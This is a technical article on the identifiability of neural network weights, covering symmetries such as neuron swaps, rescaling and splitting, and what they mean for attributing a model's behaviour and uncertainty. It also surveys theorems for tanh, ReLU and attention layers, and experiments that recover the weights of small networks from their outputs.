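# Identifiability of neural network parameters and the attribution of behaviour and uncertainty

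## What it means to identify a weight or attribute a behaviour

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm runs the network on a set of examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights to reduce this error, called the training loss. Engineers do not choose individual weights, and training does not label what each one is for. Researchers who want to explain a trained model, repair it or judge how far to trust it therefore work backwards from a particular behaviour to the weights, neurons or training examples that produced it.

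A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence allows only one value of it. The weights of a neural network may not be identifiable, because many settings of them compute exactly the same function and many functions fit the same training data. Attribution means assigning a share of a model's behaviour to one of its parts or to one of its training examples, and it has a unique answer only if those shares are identifiable.

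### A network with two neurons

Networks group their weights into neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and another adjustable number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as relu(t) = max(0, t), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The network then multiplies the neuron's activity by an output weight and adds the product to those from the other neurons.

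Two such neurons are enough to show most of the trouble:

f(x) = 2·relu(x) − relu(x − 1)

Neuron A has input weight 1, bias 0 and output weight 2. Neuron B has input weight 1, bias −1 and output weight −1. At x = 3, neuron A contributes 2 × 3 = 6 and neuron B contributes −1 × (3 − 1) = −2, so f(3) = 4. The graph of f is flat up to x = 0, where neuron A raises the slope to 2, and at x = 1 neuron B lowers the slope to 1.

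A network is overparameterised if it has more neurons or weights than its function needs. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) describes this in terms of width, with the network having more hidden neurons than the target function needs. The function f has two bends and needs two neurons, so a three-neuron network that computes f is overparameterised. Modern deep networks are usually far larger than their functions require.

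### Identifiability

The term "identifiability" comes from statistics and econometrics. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, start from the textbook definition, in which a parameter is identifiable if different values of it always produce different probability distributions for the data. They trace the term to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 separated the error caused by a finite sample from whatever would stay unknown even with infinitely many observations. Identifiability concerns only the latter.

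Their own definition covers any quantity, not just the parameters of a statistical model. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in every possible state of affairs that agrees with the evidence. If someone knows only that a number squares to 4, the number is not identifiable, because it could be 2 or −2, but its absolute value is. Similarly, the evidence about a neural network often determines certain combinations of weights without determining the individual weights.

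Weights are almost never unique, so mathematicians ask for something weaker than uniqueness. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, call a family of networks identifiable up to an equivalence relation if any two networks that compute the same function are related by it. All the weight settings that compute one function form an equivalence class. The useful results describe this class explicitly, for instance as all the settings that can be reached by reordering neurons.

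### Different weights, same function

Different weight settings can compute the same function, which Gegenfurtner (2026) calls parameter redundancy in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*. Much of this redundancy comes from symmetries. The strictest definition of a symmetry in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) is a change of the weights that leaves the output the same for every possible input.

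In the simplest case, swapping the weights of neurons A and B leaves f unchanged, because the order of addition does not affect the sum. The statement "the first neuron contributes 6" was true before the swap but is false after it. This matters little if we can recognise a neuron by what it computes instead of by its position.

Rescaling can also change the weights without changing the network's output. If we change neuron A's input weight from 1 to 4 and its output weight from 2 to 0.5, its activity at x = 3 rises from 3 to 12, but its contribution to the output is still 6. This works for any positive factor, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. For neuron B, the bias has to be scaled along with the input weight.

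The rescaling changes the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with a weight. At x = 3, the gradient for neuron A's input weight equals the output weight times x, and falls from 6 to 1.5. The gradient for the output weight equals the neuron's activity, and rises from 3 to 12. Ranking the two weights by gradient would therefore put the input weight first before the rescaling and the output weight first afterwards, although the function is the same.

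Scores on whole neurons can fail in the same way. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a paper on pruning networks, proves that rescaling can arbitrarily reorder ReLU neurons scored by the variance of their activity. On the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, neuron A's activity has variance 1.25 and neuron B's about 0.69. Multiplying B's input weight and bias by 4 and dividing its output weight by 4 raises B's variance to 11. The paper's remedy is to multiply the variance by the squared size of the outgoing weights, which cancels the rescaling factor.

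Rescaling leaves other combinations unchanged too. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) uses the product of the weights along a path from input to output. For the path through neuron A, this product is 1 × 2 = 2 before rescaling and 4 × 0.5 = 2 after. Multiplying each weight by its gradient also gives an unchanged score, 6 in all four cases.

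A layer of d neurons has d! orderings and d independent scaling factors, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) sets out, so ten neurons allow 3,628,800 orderings. Such freedoms also exist outside ReLU layers. In the transformer, the architecture behind language models, an attention head compares words using two weight matrices. Zhao and colleagues show that multiplying one matrix by any invertible matrix and undoing the change in the other leaves the output the same.

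### Splitting a neuron

Swapping and rescaling leave neuron A's contribution at 6, but if the network has a spare neuron, even that contribution is no longer fixed. Neuron A can be replaced by two copies, each with input weight 1, that divide its output weight of 2 between them. If each copy gets 1, the copies contribute 3 and 3 at x = 3. If they get 1/3 and 5/3, they contribute 1 and 5. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives the general recipe for neuron splitting, which is to copy the input weights and divide the output weight using coefficients that sum to 1. The coefficients may be negative, so the copies could also contribute 10 and −4. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) points out that splitting works for any nonlinearity because it relies only on the copies being identical.

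No score computed from the function alone can distinguish a split of 3 and 3 from a split of 1 and 5. The weight-times-gradient score, which rescaling did not change, can now be 1, 3 or 5 for the same copy depending on the split, and only the total of 6 is constant.

Engineers often add a penalty on the squared size of the weights during training, which settles the scaling but not the division into shares. The penalty is 1² + 2² = 5 for neuron A's original weights and 16.25 for the rescaled ones, and it is lowest, at 4, when both weights are √2. Rügamer's formula gives a copy with share c both of the original neuron's weights multiplied by √c, so the squares add up to 4 for every division into non-negative shares. The penalty therefore rules out 10 and −4, for which it is higher, but it is the same for 3 and 3 as for 1 and 5.

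Even the total of 6 is safe only while the copies face the same way as the original. A ReLU neuron can also look in the other direction, and be active to the left of its bend instead of the right. With three neurons and an output bias of 1, the same function can be written as

f(x) = relu(x) + relu(−x) − relu(1 − x) + 1

At x = 3, the neurons that bend at 0 now contribute a total of 3, the neuron that bends at 1 contributes nothing, and the bias contributes 1, so the output is still 4. The function does determine the size of each bend. Its slope rises by 2 at x = 0 and drops by 1 at x = 1. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, prove the general version for networks with one hidden layer. Two such ReLU networks are related by the symmetries in the paper's catalogue exactly when they have the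 same summed strength at every bend and the same remaining linear function.

The catalogue also includes groups of neurons that cancel. For example, adding relu(x + 2) with output weight 1 and an identical neuron with output weight −1 leaves f unchanged. At x = 3 they contribute 5 and −5. Yet an experimenter who switched off only the positive one would see the output drop from 4 to −1, and might well conclude that it mattered a great deal.

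A trained network has definite weights, stored in a file, so anyone can check whether the copies contribute 3 and 3 or 1 and 5. A claim about these shares can therefore be true of that file, but it is not a claim about the function and need not hold for another network with identical behaviour. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the attribution. The weights in the file are the right thing to study for editing this particular network, but probably not for explaining why a model of this kind behaves as it does.

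### Same data, different functions

So far the function has been known everywhere. In practice training sees only a finite set of examples, and Vlačić and Bölcskei note that the non-uniqueness can then only grow. Suppose the training data consist of three points: the output should be 0 at x = 0, 2 at x = 1, and 4 at x = 3. The function f fits them perfectly. So does

g(x) = 2·relu(x) − 2·relu(x − 2)

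The functions f and g both have a training loss of zero, but f(5) = 6 and g(5) = 4. This is function underdetermination, which machine-learning researchers often call underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) defines a training pipeline as underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar expected error. This becomes a problem when those predictors behave differently on inputs unlike the training data.

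One new example at x = 2, where f gives 3 and g gives 4, eliminates one of the two. More examples cannot resolve redundancy in this way, because no example at any x distinguishes copies that contribute 3 and 3 from copies that contribute 1 and 5.

The problem also occurs in language models, not only on toy data. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 410 million weights. For each size, they took five training runs that differed in their random seed and measured how far apart the runs' next-word probabilities were on 4,662 tokens of text. Between roughly step 256 and step 2,000, the runs moved sharply apart, although all of them were getting better at prediction. Runs of the larger models later drew closer together, while runs of the smallest ended about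 as far apart as they had begun. Swaps and rescalings leave every prediction unchanged, so the runs had learned different functions. They disagreed most on rare words. These models are small by current standards, and the trend with size suggests that bigger ones agree more, at least on common words.

### What gets the credit, and for what

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes attribution as a function that assigns scores for a given output to input features, training examples or model components. A component may be a single weight, a neuron or a circuit, meaning a part of the network's computation graph said to produce a given behaviour.

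The basic tool for components is ablation, which means removing or replacing a component's activity and seeing what changes. Removing neuron A changes f(3) from 4 to −2. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) applied ablation to single weights in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set one weight to zero, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. The weight passed if restoring it only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only where the rule did not apply recovered at most 25%. On fresh text, between 10% and 15% of the nonzero weights passed reliably in two models trained to have mostly zero weights, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model.

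Some single weights therefore have a describable role, but only within a particular network. Ablating neuron A's input weight changes the output by 6 at x = 3 whether the weight is 1 or 4, so rescaling does not affect the measurement. If the neuron is split into copies, however, ablating one copy's input weight changes the output by 3, 1 or 5, depending on the split.

For training examples, the natural measure is the leave-one-out effect, the change in the model's behaviour if it were retrained without one example. Influence functions estimate this from gradients, without retraining. The measure compares outputs, so redundant weights do not affect it directly, but function underdetermination does. If the training set consists of the three points above and the point at x = 2 that rules out g, retraining without that last point might return f again, leaving the prediction at x = 5 at 6, or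 it might return g, lowering the prediction to 4. The effect of the point at x = 2 is therefore 0 or −2, depending on the random starting weights.

### Uncertainty as the thing to explain

Instead of an output, one can ask what is responsible for a model's uncertainty about it. Bayesian methods begin with a prior, a probability distribution over weights before any data, and combine it with the data to get the posterior, the distribution over weights afterwards. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data itself. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right. If y is the outcome at input x, D the training data and w the weights, and the model is correctly specified, Rügamer splits the variance of a prediction as

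Var(y | x, D) = E[Var(y | x, D, w)] + Var(f_w(x))

with the mean and the last variance taken over the posterior. The first term is aleatoric and the last epistemic. If the posterior gives f and g equal probability, the predictions at x = 5 are 6 and 4 and the epistemic term is 1. At x = 3 both functions give 4 and the term is 0.

If the posterior covers only the ways of splitting neuron A, the weights vary but the prediction does not, so the epistemic term of the predictive uncertainty is 0 everywhere. Rügamer counts the remaining uncertainty about the weights as epistemic, though more data will not remove it.

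That conflicts with a common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) criticises the same definition by considering predictions. In the example with f and g, a million more measurements at 0, 1 and 3 would leave the prediction at 5 just as uncertain, while a single measurement at 5 would settle it. According to Young, whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which data one can collect.

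Epistemic uncertainty also has conflicting definitions. When only two models remain and they disagree completely, it is at its maximum if defined as disagreement, but close to zero if defined by the number of models remaining. *Position* (2025), a critical review of uncertainty in language-model agents, analyses this conflict. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes the confusion to using two words for more than two concepts. A claim that a neuron or an example "causes" a model's uncertainty is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the quantity.

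### Kinds of evidence

Mathematicians have proved theorems about when the function a network computes determines its weights, and experimenters have compared separately trained networks to see how much of their weights can be matched. Researchers can count every explanation that fits a very small network, but in language models they can only repeat a circuit search and see whether it returns the same circuit. They use influence functions to estimate the effect of training examples, and check the estimates by retraining. To study uncertainty, they use Bayesian sampling to draw many weight settings from the posterior and compare their predictions.

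## When a function determines the weights that compute it

Since the early 1990s, mathematicians have studied whether a network's weights can be worked out from its exact output for every possible input. For many networks they can, apart from the order and scale of the neurons. But every theorem has conditions, and how much we can learn from it about a trained model depends on them.

### Tanh networks

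The oldest results concern the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, a smooth S-shaped nonlinearity that runs from −1 to 1. Because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), flipping the signs of a neuron's input weights, bias and output weight leaves its contribution unchanged. Sussmann proved in 1992 that, for networks with one hidden layer, these sign flips and swaps of neurons are the only weight changes that preserve the function. Fefferman and Markel followed in 1993, and Zhao and colleagues summarise the joint result as showing that, under known conditions, two tanh networks with the same function have the same architecture and the same weights up to swaps and sign flips. In the one-layer case, the conditions are that no neuron has zero input or output weights and that no two neurons are copies or mirror images of each other. A layer of ten neurons then has 10! × 2¹⁰ equivalent settings, about 3.7 billion, which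 differ only in the order and signs of the same ten neurons.

Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, note that Fefferman's proof for deep networks uses complex analysis. A network with one input and one hidden layer shows why this helps. If the input x may be complex, tanh(z) has poles, points where it goes to infinity, at z = iπ/2 and at every further step of iπ along the imaginary axis. The poles of a neuron λ·tanh(ωx + θ) therefore lie in a vertical column that crosses the real axis at x = −θ/ω. They are π/|ω| apart, and each has strength λ/ω. These numbers determine λ, ω and θ except for a simultaneous change of all three signs, which the theorem allows. If several neurons share a column, the pole nearest the real axis belongs to the one with the largest |ω|, so we can subtract that neuron and continue with the rest.

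Fefferman's theorem needed "genericity conditions" that rule out special weights and architectures. Vlačić and Bölcskei solved the problem for tanh in full generality, including networks whose connections skip layers, settling a question Fefferman had left open. They start by observing that if two one-layer networks agree everywhere, their difference is a network whose output is always zero. Any redundancy must therefore come from shifted and scaled copies of the nonlinearity that sum to a constant. For tanh, the basic example is tanh(t) + tanh(−t) = 0.

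Other nonlinearities are worse. A clipped ReLU, c(t) = min(1, max(0, t)), satisfies

c(t) = ½·c(2t) + ½·c(2t − 1)

so two neurons can replace one. Repeating the step gives infinitely many networks of different sizes with the same function, and in this case the function does not even determine the number of neurons.

### How kinks locate a ReLU neuron

The ordinary ReLU needs a different argument, based on geometry. A ReLU network computes a linear function within each region of its input space, and the slope changes abruptly at the boundaries between regions. Each boundary is a place where some neuron switches on or off. Consider a network with two inputs, two neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second:

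f(x, y) = relu(relu(x) + relu(y) − 1)

The first-layer neurons switch on at the lines x = 0 and y = 0. With more inputs, these lines would be planes or hyperplanes. The second-layer neuron switches on where relu(x) + relu(y) = 1. From the left, this boundary runs along y = 1 to the point (0, 1), then diagonally to (1, 0), then down along x = 1. It bends exactly where it crosses a first-layer line, because one of the second-layer neuron's inputs switches on or off there.

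This lets us work backwards. First we look for kinks, for example by moving along a straight line through the input space and noting where the slope changes. Then we assign the kinks to layers. Where two boundaries from different layers cross, the one that bends belongs to the later layer.

Only three pieces of boundary are visible at (0, 1), because below that point the line x = 0 runs through a region where the second-layer neuron is off and the output is always zero. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that in this case the one piece that does not border a region of constant output belongs to the earlier layer. Here that is the piece running upwards from (0, 1), which does lie on the line x = 0.

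The direction of a first-layer line gives the ratios between the neuron's input weights, and the line's position gives the bias relative to them. Only the overall scale is missing, and rescaling makes that arbitrary. We can then compute the first layer's outputs, treat them as the inputs of a smaller network, and repeat the procedure for the next layer.

Rolnick and Kording turned this idea into a reconstruction algorithm in 2020. According to Stock and Gribonval, the algorithm assumes that neighbouring regions compute different linear functions, so that every boundary is visible. It also assumes that each neuron's boundary is connected and unbounded, and crosses the boundaries of the neurons in earlier layers. Grillo and Montúfar note that the argument shows only that no other network satisfying the same assumptions computes the function, and that it does not determine on which side of its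 boundary each neuron in the last hidden layer is active. They remove both limitations for generic weights, which avoid exact coincidences such as three lines meeting in a point, but the alternative networks must then be generic too.

These results assume access to the entire input space. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, need only part of it. They give a sufficient condition under which two networks of the same architecture that agree on a set of inputs Ω must have the same weights, up to swaps and rescaling, and therefore also agree outside Ω. They identify the weights layer by layer from the boundaries inside Ω. It follows that if a network satisfying the condition generated the data, any network of the same architecture that predicts the data with zero expected error must have the generating network's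 weights, up to swaps and rescaling.

According to Grillo and Montúfar, every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers each have at least two neurons has an open set of identifiable weight settings, so small changes to these weights preserve identifiability. It follows that the number of independent ways to vary the function is at most the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden neurons, and that some settings reach this maximum. For example, a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons and one output has 15 weights and biases and four hidden neurons, so the maximum is 11. The four missing directions are the rescalings, one for each hidden neuron. The theorem does not establish how large the open set is or whether training ends up in it.

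### An exact criterion for one hidden layer

Stock and Gribonval use the path products from the previous section, which rescaling leaves unchanged. They list the product for every path that runs to an output from an input or from a neuron's bias. For the earlier example 2·relu(x) − relu(x − 1), the list contains 2 for neuron A, −1 for neuron B, and (−1) × (−1) = 1 for B's bias. At x = 3 both neurons are on, and the output is 2 × 3 − 1 × 3 + 1 = 4.

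Suppose every hidden neuron has at least one nonzero incoming weight and at least one nonzero outgoing weight. Then two settings of the weights differ only by rescaling if and only if they have the same path products and the same signs on their weights. The signs matter because 2·relu(x) and −2·relu(−x) both have the path product 2, but at x = 3 the first equals 6 and the second equals 0.

As long as no neuron switches on or off, the output is a linear function of the path products, so each observed output gives a linear equation in them. The data rule out all nearby alternatives if they give enough independent equations. For a network with one hidden layer, n input neurons and m hidden neurons, Stock and Gribonval prove that (n + 1)(m + 1) well-chosen inputs are enough, provided no two hidden neurons share a boundary. For the example, that is six inputs. The guarantee covers only alternatives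 close to the original weights, and choosing the inputs well may require already knowing those weights.

For alternatives at any distance they give an exact criterion, again for one hidden layer. Outputs on some bounded region determine the weights, up to swaps and rescaling, if and only if no two neurons share a boundary and the network is "irreducible". The second condition comes from the identity relu(t) = relu(−t) + t. Making a neuron active on the other side of its boundary leaves a linear term behind. If we flip a group of neurons whose leftover slopes cancel, only a constant remains, and the output bias can absorb it. Stock and Gribonval's example is

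relu(−x) + relu(x − 1) = relu(x) + relu(1 − x) − 1

Both sides use two neurons, with bends at 0 and 1. At x = 3, the left side gets its output of 2 entirely from the neuron that bends at 1. On the right, the neuron that bends at 1 contributes nothing, the neuron that bends at 0 contributes 3, and the bias contributes −1. The function therefore does not determine which neuron produces the output, even though neither network has a redundant neuron.

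The network 2·relu(x) − relu(x − 1) passes the test because flipping A, B or both leaves a nonzero slope (2, −1 or 1, respectively). Its weights are therefore unique among two-neuron networks, up to swaps and rescaling. The ambiguous shares in the previous section arose only because we added a third neuron.

### What a spare neuron does to the equivalence class

A neuron with an output weight of zero contributes nothing, so its input weights can take any value. In a tanh network without spare neurons, the weight settings that compute the same function are isolated points. According to Zhao and colleagues, Şimşek and colleagues proved in 2021 that adding one neuron per layer joins the settings that differ only in the order of their neurons into one connected set.

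It works like a sliding puzzle with one empty square. Suppose neuron A is in slot 1, neuron B is in slot 2, and slot 3 has an output weight of zero. We can gradually change the input weights in slot 3 until they match A's, then gradually move A's output weight from slot 1 to slot 3. This frees slot 1, so we can move B there in the same way, which frees slot 2. Finally, we move A from slot 3 to slot 2. A and B have swapped places, and the function stayed the same throughout.

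Two trained networks can therefore lie far apart in such a set while computing the same function. Many of the points on the path between them split A or B across two slots, so a rule that matches neurons one to one would work at the ends of the path but fail at those points.

### Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks

Surplus neurons are one of several reasons that different weights can compute the same function in a deep ReLU network. In 2023, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick described several other mechanisms that produce what they called hidden symmetries, which are changes to the weights that preserve the function but are neither swaps nor rescalings. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary of their experiments, deeper networks were more likely to have hidden symmetries, while networks with wider inputs and layers were less likely to have them.

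A small change to the earlier two-input network produces one:

h(x, y) = relu(relu(x) − relu(y) − 1)

The second-layer neuron can only be on when x is greater than 1. The first neuron's kink at x = 0 lies in a region where the output is always zero, so it never shows. We can therefore shift it and compensate in the next layer. For any t ≥ −1,

h(x, y) = relu(relu(x + t) − relu(y) − (1 + t))

The same function also has a third form:

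h(x, y) = relu(relu(x − y) − relu(−y) − 1)

At x = 5 and y = −2, the original first neuron outputs 5 and the new one outputs 7, but the final output of both networks is 4. Someone who inspected the first neuron would correctly conclude that it measures x in the original network and the difference between x and y in the new one. No neuron is superfluous, because a network with a single first-layer neuron could respond to only one combination of x and y. Grillo and Montúfar construct an open set of weight settings in which no neuron is removable and the function still does not determine the weights, so networks like this are not rare exceptions.

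Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar show that for one family of networks the list of such symmetries is complete. These are the three-layer bottleneck networks, which have two hidden layers and an output layer, with a first hidden layer no wider than the input. For generic weights, one can tell whether the function determines the weights by looking only at the signs of each second-layer neuron's input weights and bias. Identifiability fails in exactly three situations:

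- Some second-layer neuron has only negative signs, so it never switches on.
- Some second-layer neuron has only positive signs, so it never switches off and acts as a linear function.
- One first-layer neuron feeds every second-layer neuron with a positive weight, while all their other weights and biases are negative. This is the case of h, where the first neuron's kink stays hidden.

If the second layer has at least two neurons, the hidden kink can shift but cannot change direction. The change from x to x − y is possible only when the second layer has a single neuron.

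The criterion also shows how common the failures are. With two first-layer neurons and one second-layer neuron, four of the eight sign patterns fail, so the function determines the weights in only half of the weight space. With ten neurons in each layer, the identifiable share is about 99%, but with ten in the first layer and 1,000 in the second it drops to about 38%, because among so many neurons at least one is likely to have all its signs equal. These shares assume that all sign patterns are equally likely, which may not hold after training. They still contradict an older claim. Stock and Gribonval report that Rolnick and Kording considered the exceptions to their assumptions to have measure zero, meaning that random weights would almost never be among them.

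Gegenfurtner and colleagues also use the complete list of symmetries to decide in polynomial time whether two generic bottleneck networks compute the same function. The procedure removes neurons that never switch on and uses the signs to check for a hidden kink. It then tries to match the visible first-layer hyperplanes of the two networks, up to order and scale. If they do not match, the functions differ. Otherwise, the procedure compares the second layers or, when a kink is hidden, checks whether a single shift t accounts for all the remaining differences.

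No similarly fast test is likely for ReLU networks in general. If the first hidden layer may be wider than the input, deciding whether a three-layer network always outputs zero is coNP-hard, so a polynomial-time method would imply that P = NP. Checking a deep network two layers at a time is not enough either. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct a network with three hidden layers whose function does not determine their weights, even though the function of each consecutive pair determines that pair's weights. This happens because the first two layers produce only a limited range of values, and the third layer's neurons are always active within that range.

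### Transformers

In a transformer, a vector represents each token of text, and attention heads pass information between the vectors. A head has four weight matrices, called query (Q), key (K), value (V) and output (O). For row vectors xᵢ and xⱼ, the score that determines how much token i draws from token j is, up to a constant factor,

sᵢⱼ = (xᵢQ)(xⱼK)ᵀ = xᵢ · QKᵀ · xⱼᵀ

Only the product QKᵀ appears in it. Take any invertible matrix M, replace Q by QM, and replace K by K(M⁻¹)ᵀ. The new product is

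QM · (K(M⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = QM · M⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ

so every score stays the same. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights aᵢⱼ that sum to 1, and the head adds the vector

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · xⱼVO

to the layer's output. This depends on V and O only through their product, so VN and N⁻¹O work just as well for any invertible N.

If a head has two dimensions, with query vector (3, 1) and key vector (2, 5), the score is 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11. One choice of M turns the query into (3, 4) and the key into (−3, 5), which gives −9 + 20 = 11. The first dimension now contributes −9 instead of 6. The function therefore determines the score but not how much each query or key dimension contributes to it. A ReLU neuron has a single free scaling factor, whereas M and N each contain 4,096 free numbers in a head with 64 dimensions.

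*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) restates a 2025 theorem by Tran and colleagues about a single layer of multi-head attention without positional encoding (the mechanism that represents each token's position). According to the theorem, outside a negligibly small set of weights, the layer has no symmetries other than those from the invertible matrices and the reordering of heads.

Real language models need token positions, and many use rotary encoding, which rotates the query and key vectors by angles that depend on the token's position. The score then contains xᵢ · QRKᵀ · xⱼᵀ, where the rotation R depends on the distance between the tokens. An invertible M now cancels only if MRM⁻¹ = R for every such rotation. Because rotary encoding rotates pairs of dimensions, each at its own speed, M can only rotate and scale within each pair. For a 64-dimensional head, this leaves M with 64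 free parameters instead of 4,096. Rotary encoding doesn't affect the freedom between V and O.

Many models also use grouped-query attention, in which several query matrices share one key matrix and one value matrix. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that, once the heads are in matching order, parameter settings that compute the same function differ only by one pair of invertible matrices per group. The proof first shows that such settings have the same products QKᵀ and VO for every head. Different factorisations of a product are related by an invertible matrix M, and because the heads in a group share their key matrix, they must all use the same M. The theorem assumes that the matrices have full rank and that no two heads have the same attention matrix. Trained heads may come close to violating both assumptions.

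Much less is known about whole transformers. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (January 2026) describes the identifiability of deep networks with non-linear attention as an open problem, even though its simplified model omits skip connections and layer normalisation. The problem is easier without softmax, and *Inherent Trade-offs when Enforcing Correct Data Symmetries in Multi-head Self-attention* (2026) credits Henry and colleagues with a proof of identifiability for that case.

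The symmetries of the separate layers may not account for all the weights that compute the same function, either. According to *The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (2026), one layer can erase the effect of all later attention scores by making the token vectors identical. Every weighted average of them is then the same vector, so the later query and key matrices could take any values without changing the output. The paper leaves open how often trained networks come near this state.

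*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves a more positive result about activations. Under nondegeneracy assumptions, if two models behave identically, an invertible linear map plus a shift turns the final-layer vectors of one into those of the other. Any quantity that can be read linearly from one model's final layer can therefore be read linearly from the other's, though individual coordinates need not correspond.

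### Exact functions and trained models

Most of these theorems assume that two functions are exactly equal on an open set, a region that contains a small ball of inputs around each of its points. A training set is a finite list of points, so it contains no such region, and a kink between the points can move or disappear without changing any observed output. Even unlimited data would not satisfy this assumption for language models. Their input vectors come from a fixed vocabulary, so there are only finitely many possible inputs of any given length, while the theorems also require equality at the vectors in between.

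The proofs also exclude networks with redundant parts, or consider only generic weights. The second assumption sounds harmless, since trained weights will hardly ever contain two exactly identical neurons. But large trained networks are usually overparameterised, and a theorem about exact equality treats two nearly identical neurons as entirely distinct. Compare

relu(x) + relu(x − 0.001)

with

⅓·relu(x) + 5⁄3·relu(x − 0.001)

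Both of these networks pass Stock and Gribonval's test, so each network's exact function determines its weights. The two functions never differ by more than 0.0007, but the neurons' shares are equal in one network and in a ratio of one to five in the other. Anyone who cannot measure outputs to within 0.0007 cannot tell which division is correct.

One would need inverse stability, a guarantee that networks with similar functions also have similar weights, once we allow for the symmetries. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a proof that this fails in general if we judge the similarity of functions by the largest difference between their outputs. For any depth, any commonly used nonlinearity and at least three neurons in the first hidden layer, there are sequences of networks whose outputs approach zero everywhere while their weights grow without limit, whichever equivalent weights one chooses,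 even though setting every weight to zero would give the zero function exactly. Stability results exist for some shallow networks, under conditions on the weights or with a measure that also compares slopes, but for deep ReLU networks they were still largely missing in 2023.

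## Recovering and matching the weights of trained networks

In practice, researchers have only a finite number of outputs from a trained network, and they have used these to reconstruct the weights of small networks. They have also trained the same architecture twice and measured how much of the difference between the two networks comes from symmetry.

### Reconstructing weights from outputs

Since 2020, cryptographers have studied whether someone who can choose a network's inputs and see its outputs can work out its weights. As in the ReLU theorems, the kinks in the output give each neuron's input weights up to a common factor. Only the sign of this factor matters, so the cryptographers find it separately. *Normal Alignment* (2026) accordingly defines the goal as recovering the weights up to unavoidable symmetries, such as the order and positive scaling of the neurons.

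Depth was the main obstacle to recovering weights. According to *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025), Carlini and colleagues recovered a network with 100,000 parameters in less than an hour in 2020, but neither their method nor its successors got much beyond the third hidden layer. Liu and colleagues reconstructed two networks, each with eight hidden layers of eight neurons. One was trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the other on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

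Liu and colleagues recovered 99.7% of the weights that affect the output in the MNIST network and 99.9% in the CIFAR-10 network. These percentages make the recovery look better than it was, because about 93% of the MNIST network's weights are in its first layer, which is the easiest to recover. In its fifth, sixth and seventh layers, the share recovered was between 85% and 88%. One missing weight can also make the output wrong for many inputs. They therefore estimated the share of the input space where the output depends on no missing weight, which was 75% for the MNIST network and 73% for the CIFAR-10 network. On those inputs, the reconstructed outputs were off by less than 0.04%. With 16 neurons per layer, the reconstruction broke down at the seventh layer.

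To see why weights were missing, they repeated the attack on each layer with the earlier layers already known. About 100 of the MNIST network's missing weights had no effect on the output anywhere in the region they searched, because the two neurons that each weight connects were never active together. These weights are therefore not identifiable from outputs in that region. Eight others did affect the output, but the attack could not recover them even with twice as many kinks. For each of them, all the kinks of the later neuron lay where the earlier neuron was off, so the kinks did not depend on the weight between the two. The failure to recover these eight is a limit of the method and not necessarily of identifiability.

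Liu and colleagues used the network's raw numerical outputs, whereas Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, used only the predicted class, such as "dog" or "cat". In networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, Ito and colleagues recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never active. The reconstructed networks predicted the same class as the originals for over 98% of 100,000 random-noise inputs.

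Class labels determine less about a network than its raw outputs do. If the scores for two classes are 2 and 5, doubling both and adding 10 gives 14 and 20, and the second class still scores higher. Labels therefore cannot determine the overall scale of the scores or any amount added equally to all of them. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) points out that a copy can agree with a classifier on a test set without having its weights, and reports label agreement and weight recovery separately.

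These experiments confirm that the weights of some trained networks can be recovered up to the expected symmetries. But the researchers knew the architecture, could choose any input and had high-precision arithmetic. Layers of 8 or 16 neurons also leave little room for the spare copies that make the weights of large networks ambiguous.

### Matching neurons between two networks

If we train the same architecture twice from different random weights, we have no reason to expect the fifth neuron of one network to resemble the fifth neuron of the other. We therefore learn very little from comparing the weights directly unless we first pair up the neurons.

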